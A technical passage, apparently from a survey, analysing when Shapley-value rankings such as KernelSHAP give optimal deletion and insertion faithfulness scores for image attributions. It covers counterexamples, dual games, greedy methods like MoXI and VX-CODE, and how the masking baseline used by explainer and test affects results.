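In the deletion test, a group stops contributing as soon as its highest-ranked member disappears. In the insertion test, it starts contributing only when its lowest-ranked member appears. Write $I(u)$ for the interaction of group $u$, and $\text{first}(u)$ and $\text{last}(u)$ for the positions of its highest- and lowest-ranked members. Adding up the scores of the $d-1$ images between the two ends of each curve gives

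$$\text{deletion sum}=(d-1)\,v(\varnothing)+\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\bigl(\text{first}(u)-1\bigr)I(u),$$

$$\text{insertion sum}=(d-1)\,v(\varnothing)+\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\bigl(d-\text{last}(u)\bigr)I(u).$$

The ranking affects the area under each curve only through these sums. The deletion score is the deletion sum plus half of each end score, all divided by $d$. Hama and colleagues trace the deletion curve from the blank image upwards and measure how far it lies below a straight line between its ends. Higher is better on their measure, but the same ranking is best on both.

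Features with large separate effects should be ranked first in both the deletion and insertion tests, but the best order differs between the tests when features interact. Masking one member of a group early is enough to remove a positive interaction in the deletion test, while all the members must be inserted early to gain it in the insertion test. With a negative interaction, holding back just one member improves the insertion result, while keeping the whole group until late improves the deletion result.

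### Additive scores and logistic regression

If the class score is a sum of separate contributions, sorting by Shapley value gives both the lowest deletion curve and the highest insertion curve, because the formulas for the two curves then have no interaction terms.

Hama and colleagues extend this to any strictly increasing function of a sum. In logistic regression, for example, the logit is a sum and the probability is an S-shaped function of it, which creates interactions of every order. Suppose the logit is −3 for the blank image, and the face, wing and water add 3, 2 and 1 to it. The face alone raises the probability by 0.45 and the wing alone by 0.22, but together they raise it by 0.83. The Shapley values of the probability are 0.51, 0.27 and 0.12, in the same order as the contributions to the logit.

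The proof swaps two neighbours in the ranking, $i$ and $j$, which changes only one image in the deletion test. If $T$ is the set of regions ranked below both, that image shows $T$ and $j$ when $i$ is deleted first, and $T$ and $i$ when $j$ is deleted first. If $i$ contributes more to the logit, the image without $i$ has the lower logit and therefore the lower probability. Any incorrectly ordered ranking has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them improves the curve. The Shapley ranking is in the right order because $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is an average, over sets $T$, of the differences $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$, none of which is negative.

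This argument relies on only one property of logistic regression: if $i$ ranks above $j$, replacing $i$ with $j$ never raises the score, whatever else is visible. Any classifier that has this property on an image has the same guarantee for that image. The Shapley ranking then gives the lowest possible score at every deletion step, and therefore the smallest area under the curve.

A linear classifier with three or more classes satisfies the condition for its logits but not necessarily for its probabilities. One region may lower the logit of one competing class, while a second region lowers the logit of another. The other visible regions can then affect which of the two raises the explained class's probability more.

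Møller and colleagues state a related condition under which the best ranking is best at every step. The best-scoring set of each size must contain the best-scoring set with one fewer region, so that a single ranking can produce them all. They call this condition "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but point out that anyone who shows a single importance map already assumes it.

### The counterexample

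In the seabird game, the face adds more than the wing or the water in every context. The wing adds more than the water on the blank image, but less when the face is already present.

The deletion test compares the wing and the water after the face has been removed, and the wing should be removed next, whereas the insertion test compares them with the face already visible, and the water should be added next. The Shapley value averages the two comparisons and ranks the wing slightly above the water. The Shapley ranking therefore gives the best deletion order, with a sum of 4 compared with 5 for face, water, wing. Its insertion sum is worse, at 6.5 compared with 7.

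This counterexample comes from Hama and colleagues, who left the interaction between the first two regions as a free number $A$. The Shapley values are $3+A/2$, $2+A/2$ and 1, so the ranking stays the same when $A$ is above −2. Swapping the second and third regions improves insertion when $A$ is below −1. Every value of $A$ between −2 and −1 therefore gives a counterexample, and the seabird game uses −1.5.

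With only two regions, the Shapley ranking always gives the best deletion curve, because there is no third region to change the comparison. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) reports that the Shapley value can rank the wrong one of two features first, more often when the features are strongly correlated. This doesn't contradict the two-region result, because the paper uses a different curve, which measures how close the prediction is to the original one. A feature that pushes the prediction above the original counts as an error on that curve but improves the score in the insertion test.

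### The dual game

The seabird game might suggest that Shapley values suit deletion better than insertion. A second game with the same Shapley values gives the opposite result. Hama and colleagues do not use this second game, but game theorists know it as the dual:

$$v^*(S)=v(D)-v(D\setminus S).$$

The original game measures the score a set of regions produces alone, and the dual measures the score the image loses without them. For voting games, where every coalition either wins or loses, *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) describes the dual as the power to block. A coalition wins in the dual if the remaining voters cannot win in the original game. The Shapley–Shubik index, the Shapley value for voting games, is self-dual, meaning it gives each voter the same power in both games.

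The same holds for any game. When region $i$ joins $S$ in the dual, the change in score is

$$v^*(S\cup\{i\})-v^*(S)=v(D\setminus S)-v\bigl(D\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\bigr).$$

This is what region $i$ contributes in the original game when it joins all the other regions outside $S$. Each region therefore gets the same credit when the regions are revealed in some order in the dual game as when they are revealed in the reverse order in the original. The Shapley value averages this credit over all orders, and every order has a reverse, so the two games have the same Shapley values.

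The dual of the seabird game has these scores:

| Visible regions | none | face | wing | water | face, wing | face, water | wing, water | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v^*$ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The face and wing now score 1.5 more together than the sum of their separate scores, so their interaction has changed from −1.5 to +1.5. The Shapley values are still 2.25, 1.25 and 1. These are the sums for all six rankings, with the best in bold:

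| Ranking | Original: deletion | Original: insertion | Dual: deletion | Dual: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| face, wing, water (Shapley) | **4** | 6.5 | 2.5 | **5** |
| face, water, wing | 5 | **7** | **2** | 4 |
| wing, face, water | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| wing, water, face | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| water, face, wing | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| water, wing, face | 6.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley ranking now has the best insertion sum but not the best deletion sum. In general, a ranking's deletion sum in the dual game is $(d-1)\,v(D)$ minus its insertion sum in the original game. So if the Shapley ranking misses the best deletion sum in one game, it misses the best insertion sum in the dual by the same amount.

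So the Shapley value has no inherent advantage on either test. It may still do better on one of them for real photographs if classifiers have more interactions in which evidence works jointly than in which it overlaps, or the reverse. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that the dual of a convex game is concave. In a convex game, a region's contribution never shrinks as more regions become visible, and in a concave game it never grows. Duality therefore swaps evidence that works jointly with evidence that overlaps.

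### Insertion minus deletion

Many papers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Shapley values have a much closer connection to this difference. Subtracting the two sums gives a formula that Hama and colleagues also derive:

$$\text{insertion sum}-\text{deletion sum}=\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\bigl(d+1-\text{first}(u)-\text{last}(u)\bigr)I(u).$$

They use it to show that the difference averages zero over random rankings, whatever the interactions. It also has a consequence that they do not mention. A single region in position $r_i$ has the weight $d+1-2r_i$. A pair has the weight $d+1-r_i-r_j$, which is the average of its members' weights. We can therefore give half of the pair's interaction to each member, just as the Shapley value does. If no three or more regions interact, the whole difference becomes

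$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d+1-2r_i)\,\phi_i,$$

and sorting by Shapley value makes it as large as possible. In the seabird game, the Shapley ranking has a difference of 2.5, against 2 for its closest rival.

This guarantee covers many more games than the one for logistic regression, but it does not cover interactions among three regions. Suppose two wheels and a frame together add 3 points when all three are visible and nothing otherwise, while the rider adds 1.2. The Shapley values are 1 for each bicycle part and 1.2 for the rider. The Shapley ranking therefore puts the rider first, which gives a difference of 0.6, but putting the rider second gives 1.2.

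The guarantee also requires the same baseline in both tests, so it does not cover the tests as Petsiuk and colleagues run them.

### Two eyes, two wheels

Two simple cases show what these interactions could look like in an image. In the first, either of a bird's eyes adds 3 points to the classifier's score, the second eye adds nothing more, and the beak adds 1. In the second, a bicycle's two wheels add 3 points together but nothing separately, and the handlebars add 1. The two games are duals, so both give each eye or wheel a Shapley value of 1.5 and the beak or handlebars a value of 1.

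| Ranking | Eyes: deletion | Eyes: insertion | Wheels: deletion | Wheels: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both of the pair, then the other region (Shapley) | **5** | 6 | 2 | **3** |
| one of the pair, the other region, the rest of the pair | 7 | **7** | **1** | 1 |
| the other region, then the pair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The best deletion order for the bird masks both eyes before the beak, because either eye alone preserves all 3 points. The best insertion order shows one eye and then the beak, because the second eye is redundant. For the bicycle, masking one wheel removes all 3 points, so the best deletion order masks the handlebars next.

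A greedy search also fails to find the best ranking because of the eyes. Masking one eye alone changes nothing, so the search masks the beak first and ends with a sum of 6. The Shapley ranking gets 5, even though its first step changes nothing. No ranking can be best at every step here, because the best single region to mask is the beak and the best pair is the two eyes.

The result for the eyes holds more generally. Suppose the evidence falls into separate groups, and any one member of a group supplies its full worth. In a group worth $a$ with $m$ members, each member has a Shapley value of $a/m$. The group contributes $a$ until its last member is masked, so there is no benefit in masking members of other groups in between. Suppose a second group is worth $b$ and has $n$ members. Masking the first group before the second leaves $b$ in place for $m$ more steps, while the opposite order leaves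 $a$ in place for $n$ more steps. The first group should therefore go first if $bm<an$, that is, if $a/m>b/n$. This is the Shapley order, so the Shapley ranking gives the best deletion curve, provided that it doesn't interleave the members of tied groups. By duality, it gives the best *insertion* curve when each group needs all of its members.

This rule can fail when groups overlap. Suppose the score gains 2 points if region 1 or region 2 is visible, another 2 if region 1 or region 3 is visible, and 0.5 if region 2 is visible. The Shapley values of regions 1, 2 and 3 are then 2, 1.5 and 1. Masking region 1 first doesn't change the score, because regions 2 and 3 still provide all the evidence. Masking in the order 2, 1, 3 gives a deletion sum of 6, compared with 6.5 for the Shapley order.

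Some regions lower the class score, for instance because they show an object from a competing class. In an additive game, these regions have negative Shapley values and belong at the end of the ranking in both tests. Sorting by absolute value would mask the strongly negative regions early and raise the deletion curve.

Masking a region with a positive Shapley value can raise the score. In the changed seabird game, the water has a Shapley value of 1, but masking it in the intact image raises the score.

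### Building the order one region at a time

A method can measure each region only in the context where the test will use it, instead of averaging over all contexts. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) does this with MoXI. MoXI is a greedy search, but the paper describes each step in terms of Shapley values and interactions.

For insertion, MoXI first picks the region that scores highest alone. It then treats the set $S$ of chosen regions as one large region and adds whichever region $b$ maximises

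$$\bigl(v(\{b\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr)+\bigl(v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

The first bracket is the region's separate effect, which Sumiyasu and colleagues call its self-context Shapley value. The second is its interaction with the regions already chosen. If $b$ repeats evidence that is already visible, the second bracket is negative and $b$ is chosen later. For deletion, MoXI starts from the intact image and measures the effect of masking each region, given the regions already masked.

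Separate effects are a much cruder measure than Shapley values. Covert and colleagues note that such measures use only a single marginal contribution and neglect complex interactions. MoXI accounts for some of these interactions at every step.

Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with images of four handwritten digits, where the correct answer is the sum of the different digits present. If the digits are 8, 8, 3 and 1, the answer is 12, because the second 8 does not count. With this sum as the score, the Shapley values are 4, 4, 3 and 1. Inserting the digits in Shapley order adds both eights first, so the score is only 8 after two steps, while inserting an 8 and then the 3 gives 11. On such images, MoXI gave higher accuracy than Shapley values after two and three digits. They tested only insertion on this task. By the argument for redundant groups, the Shapley order is the best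 possible for deletion, because it removes both eights before the 3.

They also tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly, each divided into 196 patches. With 4% of the patches visible, accuracy was 90% for MoXI, 25% for Shapley values, 4% for attention rollout (which uses the transformer's internal attention weights) and 2% for Grad-CAM (which uses gradients). In the deletion test, masking 10% of the patches lowered accuracy to 16% with MoXI, but only to about 79% with attention rollout or Grad-CAM.

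The two MoXI maps often differ as we would expect from the seabird game. For a photograph of a duck, the insertion map includes patches of the sea, because the background adds new information once part of the duck is visible. The deletion map covers only the duck, because the search must remove the rest of the bird before the network stops recognizing it.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extend MoXI to object detectors. Their method, VX-CODE, can choose several patches at once, which helps when patches matter only in combination. Its score measures how well the predicted box and class match the original detection.

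Yamauchi and colleagues also define the $\pi^*$-index, a value based on the best possible order. It gives each region the change in score at its place in that order, whereas the Shapley value averages that change over all orders. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so VX-CODE uses a greedy search, which is not guaranteed to find it. They state that the index is additive, but their proof uses the same order for two games and their sum, and the best order usually differs between games.

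The table compares VX-CODE with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, and SSGrad-CAM++, which uses gradients. It covers two detectors on two collections of photographs, with 1,000 detections each:

| Method | DETR on COCO: deletion | DETR on COCO: insertion | Faster R-CNN on VOC: deletion | Faster R-CNN on VOC: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | 0.053 | 0.904 | 0.067 | 0.827 |
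| VX-CODE, three patches at a time | **0.052** | **0.909** | **0.063** | 0.850 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.114 | 0.871 | 0.140 | **0.890** |
| D-RISE | 0.149 | 0.839 | 0.206 | 0.783 |

VX-CODE's deletion score was roughly half that of the best competing method. But on insertion with Faster R-CNN, it scored lower than SSGrad-CAM++, even though it searches directly for high insertion scores. In a separate test with 100 detections, VX-CODE did better than estimated Shapley values on both deletion and insertion, with less computation.

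The comparisons are somewhat unfair to Shapley values. Both papers estimated the values with a sample size of 200, so sampling error may account for part of the gap. MoXI and VX-CODE also use a separate order for each test, while Shapley values give one order for both. In the seabird game, no single order wins both tests, so using separate orders would be enough to beat the Shapley values.

### KernelSHAP on two tables of data

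Real models rarely meet the exact conditions of these theorems, so Hama and colleagues also compared KernelSHAP with other methods on two fully connected neural networks. One predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, and the other predicted invariant mass from 16 features of electron collisions recorded at CERN. As the baseline for each house or collision, they used a similar one with a very different prediction.

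The main competitor was integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. For a smooth increasing function of a sum, it gives the same optimal order as the Shapley values. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but takes a single large step instead of many small ones. The results are areas between the curve and a straight line, so higher is better for deletion as well as insertion:

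| Method | Houses: deletion | Houses: insertion | Collisions: deletion | Collisions: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.423 | **0.628** | **16.75** | **18.54** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.422 | 0.572 | 16.32 | 18.29 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.425** | 0.548 | 16.65 | 18.12 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.499 | 15.85 | 17.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.185 | 0.206 | 7.94 | 7.62 |
| Gradient only | −0.098 | −0.093 | 0.23 | −1.31 |
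| Random order | −0.023 | −0.020 | −0.27 | −0.38 |

KernelSHAP was the best method overall. In the deletion test on the houses, it practically tied with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which are much faster. It also came first in both tests on the collision data when the baseline was a random collision or the average of all collisions.

KernelSHAP did not always do well on the deletion test when it did well on the insertion test. Across individual collisions, the correlation between the two results was 0.82 with the similar baselines but −0.28 with random ones.

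These experiments compare methods with one another, not with the best possible deletion order. For the collisions, Hama and colleagues scored all 65,536 coalitions to get exact Shapley values, and the same scores would be enough to find the best order. One can work up through the coalitions from the blank input, storing for each one the order of remaining deletions with the lowest total score. This takes about half a million comparisons and no further queries. An image with 16 regions would need no more queries or comparisons than this, so researchers could measure how far the Shapley ranking falls short of the best order for real classifiers.

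The experiments give some reason to expect KernelSHAP to do well on deletion for images, because it did well on models with interactions, where its ranking isn't guaranteed to give the best curve. But its values were exact for the collisions, and it used 120,000 samples for the houses. Sampling error would be much larger for an image with 50 regions and 2,000 queries. The baselines in the experiments were also real, fairly similar examples, whereas an image test often replaces regions with black or grey.

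## When the explainer and the test mask the image in the same way

The guarantees for the Shapley ranking hold only if KernelSHAP and the deletion test use the same masking game, which means the same masking baseline, the same regions, and the same model output as the class score. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that deletion tests and explanation methods that remove features both require all of these choices. If the choices match, KernelSHAP queries the model on the same kind of images as the test, whereas a gradient method such as Grad-CAM uses only the intact image.

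An explainer that masks the image in the same way as the test does not always get the best score on it. In the seabird game, occlusion masks the same regions with the same baseline as the test, but it ranks them face, water, wing, for a deletion score of 2.42. The Shapley order gets a better score, 2.08. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which deals with language models, argues that a method that zeroes features just as the test does should in theory be the upper bound on that test, but the seabird game is a counterexample.

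### The output and the regions

Deletion tests differ in the output they track. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes the standard version as using the softmax score, which is the class probability, while others use the logit. Blücher and colleagues use the probability in their test but its logarithm in their Shapley values, and this difference alone can change a ranking. Suppose a classifier returns these probabilities for four masked copies of an image:

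| Visible regions | 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Region 1 ranks above region 2 if showing it instead of region 2 raises the score on average. When the score is the probability, this swap adds 0.01 on the blank image and subtracts 0.20 when region 3 is also shown, so region 2 ranks higher. When the score is the logarithm of the probability, the swap adds 0.69 and subtracts only 0.29, so region 1 ranks higher. If region 3 is masked last, a deletion test that tracks the probability gives a better result when region 2 is masked before region 1, because the first step then leaves a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.80. The Shapley values of the log-probability are correct for the game scored by log-probability, but this test uses the probability itself.

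The explainer and the test can also mask different regions. In a 224-by-224 image with 50 regions, each region has about 1,000 pixels. A test that masks 1% of the pixels per step needs two steps for each region, so about half of its images contain a half-masked region. KernelSHAP never runs the model on such images. A test that masks whole regions avoids this mismatch, but it fixes the resolution at which it compares the methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that finer grids improve a map's deletion score and worsen its insertion score. From one grid size to a finer one, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score fell from 0.402 to 0.340.

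The outline of a masked region can also reveal what was in it. If a superpixel follows the edge of a bird, painting it black leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that this leakage strongly affected the results of removal tests. If KernelSHAP uses the same superpixels and fill as the deletion test, its queries contain the same silhouettes, so its values already reflect the classifier's response to them.

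### One photograph, two baselines

The baseline usually matters most. Take a photograph of a tern, a pale seabird with a black cap, and a classifier whose score is a simple function of the brightness of three regions, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

$$\text{score}=1-4\,(\text{cap})+2\,(\text{wing})+1\,(\text{water}).$$

A dark cap and a bright wing both count as evidence for a tern. Because the score is a weighted sum of the regions' brightnesses, a region's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its brightness in the photograph and in the baseline.

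| | Cap | Wing | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in the photograph | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Brightness after blurring | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value with a black baseline | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value with a blurred baseline | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a black baseline, the cap gets no attribution despite having the largest weight, because painting a black region black changes nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about any superpixel that already has the fill colour. With a blurred baseline, the cap ranks first, and the water now gets no attribution because it was already smooth.

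Each ranking wins the deletion test that uses its own baseline:

| Ranking | Deletion score, black | Deletion score, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| From the black baseline: wing, water, cap | **1.55** | 2.47 |
| From the blurred baseline: cap, wing, water | 2.32 | **1.33** |

The classifier, photograph and explanation method are the same throughout, and there is no sampling error. A single KernelSHAP map therefore can't match both standard tests, because deletion uses black and insertion uses blur.

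Something similar happens with real classifiers. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) divided small CIFAR-10 photographs into an 8-by-8 grid. The Shapley values fell mainly on the background when the baseline was zero, and mainly on the object when the baseline colours were learned for each square. But not every change of baseline has such a large effect. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) got similar results with zeros and with the mean colour, and avoided blurring because the result depends on the width of the blur.

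### Which methods a zero baseline favours

Methods other than KernelSHAP can also benefit from matching the test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + c$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. It proves that gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all give the lowest possible deletion score if the test replaces pixels with zero. This is because setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers $f(x)$ by $w_i x_i$, and all four methods rank the pixels by this product.

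Shapley values do too. For a baseline $b$, revealing pixel $i$ always changes the score by the same amount, whatever else is visible, so

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-b_i)=w_i x_i\quad\text{when } b_i=0.$$

KernelSHAP therefore ties with the other four. Gradient times input produces the same ranking with one gradient calculation, while KernelSHAP needs roughly as many queries as there are pixels. So a good deletion score on a nearly linear model with a zero baseline is not evidence that averaging over coalitions helped.

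In Picard and colleagues' second proposition, the test masks a pixel by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it instead of replacing it. They conclude that the best rankings now come from the plain gradient, $w_i$, and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Only the gradient matters in this case, but the direction in their proof is wrong. The noise averages ½, so masking pixel $i$ changes the score by $+w_i/2$ on average. Masking the pixels with the largest positive weights first would therefore raise the score as fast as possible. The lowest deletion curve comes from the reverse order, and the plain gradient would be best only if the test subtracted the noise.

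If KernelSHAP also masked pixels with this noise, its exact values would be $-w_i/2$, which rank the pixels correctly. So for a linear model, Shapley values give the best ranking with any baseline that the explainer and the test share, and so does occlusion. Plain gradients and gradient times input have no baseline setting, so they can match the test's baseline only by chance.

### Deletion rankings on ImageNet

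Picard and colleagues then measured how much the baseline matters for a real network, a ResNet50 classifier, by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their baselines included single colours, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequency components. They generated all explanations with one software library's default settings, so the maps stayed the same while the test's baseline changed. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed considerably from one baseline to another, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method. They did not measure how each method would have scored if its own baseline had changed with the test's.

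The insertion rankings were steadier across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. But on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images out of distribution for the network, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to ordinary ones. Picard and colleagues judged this by the distance between the network's internal representation of a masked image and the nearest representation from a set of normal images. They suggest that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the masked image back into distribution, whatever fill is used.

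Part of this contrast comes from how the two tests work. A good insertion ranking restores the class score while most of the image is still masked, so much of the area under its curve comes from heavily masked images. A good deletion ranking makes the score drop sharply early on, so nearly all of the area under its curve comes from the first few steps. Stable insertion rankings are therefore weak evidence that insertion is the better test. Insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer than on ResNet50.

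Masking isolated pixels can lower the class score even if it removes little information. For this reason, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution-based masking with random masking. Masking KernelSHAP's compact regions produces fewer isolated masked pixels than masking by a ranking of individual pixels, which could affect a comparison between the two.

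Changing the baseline doesn't always change the ranking of methods much. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that add up gradients along paths from generative models. On CIFAR-10, one had the better deletion score with zeros and the other with blurring, but the scores with zeros were nearly tied at 0.444 and 0.456, with a standard deviation of almost 1 for both.

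### Subtracting one test from the other

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the fill. They tested 40 masking strategies, which combined five fills, several kinds and numbers of regions, and three networks. To measure how destructive each strategy was, they masked regions in random order and averaged the class probability over the whole curve. The fill had the largest effect on this average, with an interquartile range of 0.188, followed by the number of regions (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037). Two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture responded very differently to flat patches. One was trained with a more elaborate procedure that heavily altered the training images, and it still recognised the object with much of the image masked.

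Three gradient-based or backpropagation methods illustrate how the rankings can conflict:

| Place | Training-image fill: most important first | Training-image fill: least important first | Diffusion fill: most important first | Diffusion fill: least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

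LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the class score back through the network's layers, and saliency is the plain gradient. The training-image fill copies pixels from another photograph, while the diffusion fill uses a generative model to generate plausible content. Integrated gradients drops from first to last when only the fill or only the direction changes, but ranks first again when both change.

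Masking the least important regions first is the same as insertion in reverse. Blücher and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the score for this order and call the result the symmetric relevance gain. This difference averages zero over random rankings with any fill, so the subtraction removes the general level of the curves, which depends heavily on the fill. In their tests, the combined score ranked the methods consistently across all 40 strategies.

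Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and the rankings by combined score still changed with the baseline. They describe the combined score as no more stable than the separate tests. They say the earlier results differed because those experiments lacked baselines that remove a lot of information. The combined score may well be more stable across similar baselines, but the choice of baseline still matters.

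Switching from deletion alone to insertion minus deletion does not remove the advantage KernelSHAP gets when the explainer and the test mask the image in the same way. It could even increase that advantage, because the Shapley ranking's guarantee covers more games for the combined score than for deletion alone.

### Changing the masking after the explanation

One can measure the effect of using the same masking in the explainer and the test by keeping a ranking fixed and changing only how the test masks. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that forecast time series such as temperatures and exchange rates. Instead of image regions, it ranked "cells", each of which is one variable at one time step. It computed Shapley values with masked cells set to their training average, using the reduction in forecast error as the payoff. It then deleted cells in steps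 of 10% and weighted early losses of accuracy most heavily, so a higher score is better.

Their second test used conditional masking, which fills each masked cell with its expected value given the visible cells, according to a Gaussian model of the training data. The table covers 27 runs, one for each combination of three datasets, three kinds of forecaster and three training seeds. PAX-TS, the main competing method, makes small local changes to the input instead of computing Shapley values.

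| Ranking | Average fill: median score | Average fill: runs ahead of PAX-TS | Conditional fill: median score | Conditional fill: runs ahead of PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, from random orders | 0.931 | 24 | 0.097 | 3 |
| Shapley, from a regression | 0.929 | 24 | 0.053 | 4 |
| Shapley, ignoring plus and minus signs | 0.901 | 16 | **0.269** | 17 |
| Masking one cell at a time | 0.892 | 10 | 0.216 | 11 |
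| PAX-TS | 0.902 | | 0.212 | |

The Shapley ranking fell from 24 wins in 27 runs to 3. The regression version, the closest to KernelSHAP, dropped just as sharply. Losing the match cannot be the whole reason, because masking one cell at a time also used the average fill to build its ranking and so lost its match too, yet it held up much better. The Shapley ranking had beaten it in 26 runs but now beat it in only 11. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. They also computed Shapley values with conditional masking, but only to check which time steps mattered most. They report no deletion test of rankings based on those values, so we don't know whether matching the masking again would have restored the Shapley ranking's lead.

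This is only an indirect warning for image classifiers. Neighbouring pixels predict one another much as neighbouring temperature readings do, so an inpainted fill could have a similar effect. But Zhao and colleagues explained forecast errors, not class scores. They also made one ranking from 24 stretches of data and tested it on 24 others, whereas a KernelSHAP map for a photograph is tested on that same photograph.

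A study of real images shows that a poor fill can hide almost all differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on 116 breast MRI scans, using a transformer that sorts them into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared three fixed fills with attention masking, which removes a patch from the network's calculations altogether. Lower scores are better:

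| Method | Black | Scan's minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

The best method beat a random ranking by 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed fills in general leave the methods close to random, but their results support this mainly for black, which they set far below any intensity in the test scans. Filling with each scan's minimum intensity separated the methods almost as well as attention masking did. The top two methods swapped places, but the margins were well within the statistical uncertainty.

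The study did not include KernelSHAP or any other Shapley method, so it provides no direct evidence about using the same masking in the explainer and the test. But its results raise a practical concern about black patches. If they disrupt a network so badly that masking patches in any order lowers the score, KernelSHAP queries that use them will also mostly measure the disruption. Attention masking could replace black patches in both, but it requires a transformer and access to its internals.

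The opposite experiment keeps the test fixed and changes the explainer's baseline. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values on five tabular datasets about health, credit, income and fraud. They trained networks to predict the values so that all eight definitions had the same computing budget. The zero baseline had the best deletion score (0.11, compared with 0.19 for the mean baseline and 0.15 to 0.20 for the rest) and the second-best insertion score.

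We would expect this result from matched masking if the test also set removed features to zero, but the paper does not specify what value the test used. The scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.08 for the zero baseline and 0.13 for the mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that results may differ for images. In a table, zero can mean different things, such as no previous loans or a missing entry, while in an image it is usually black or, after normalisation, the average colour. Their study also asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to review cases using these explanations. The participants rated the zero-baseline explanations as less clear than average, even though these had the best deletion score.

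### Is a matched test a fair test?

A good argument for using the same masking in both is that KernelSHAP explains a particular masking game, so a test of how well it explained that game should use the same game. In the tern example, the ranking from the black baseline scores 2.47 on a blurred test, where the best possible score is 1.33. Its Shapley values are still exact, but they describe how the model's score responds to blacking out parts of the image, while the blurred test measures how it responds to blurring them.

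This argument works for comparing methods that explain the same game, such as KernelSHAP and occlusion with the same regions and fill. If KernelSHAP wins there, its advantage must come from how it weights the coalitions, or from its number of queries if the budgets differ. The argument works less well for comparisons with Grad-CAM or plain gradients, which don't use a fill. If KernelSHAP beats them on a matched test, it may have found better evidence about the photograph, or it may just have adapted to the fill.

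A matched test also can't detect errors shared by the explainer and the test. Suppose the classifier mistakes a black patch in the sky above the tern for an umbrella, and the tern's score drops by 1 point. KernelSHAP will attribute up to 1 point to that patch of sky, and the deletion test will confirm that masking it lowers the score. Both describe the game correctly, but the sky contained no evidence for a tern, and a test with a different fill would probably show this. Blücher and colleagues describe a real case in which the masking pattern itself pushes the classifier towards classes such as "checkerboard".

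*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an uninformative baseline, a neutral fill for the masked pixels, may not exist. Inpainting looks more natural than black, but it can restore the evidence that the mask removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An inpainting model would replace the snow with more snow, and then the dog with snow too. They also show two very different masks that led to nearly the same reconstructed image and the same deletion score.

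They propose generating a baseline image for each network that makes the inputs to its final layer zero. This image removed more information than the usual fills and stayed closer to ordinary images. KernelSHAP could also use such an image as its baseline, but creating it requires the network's gradients, which KernelSHAP otherwise doesn't need.

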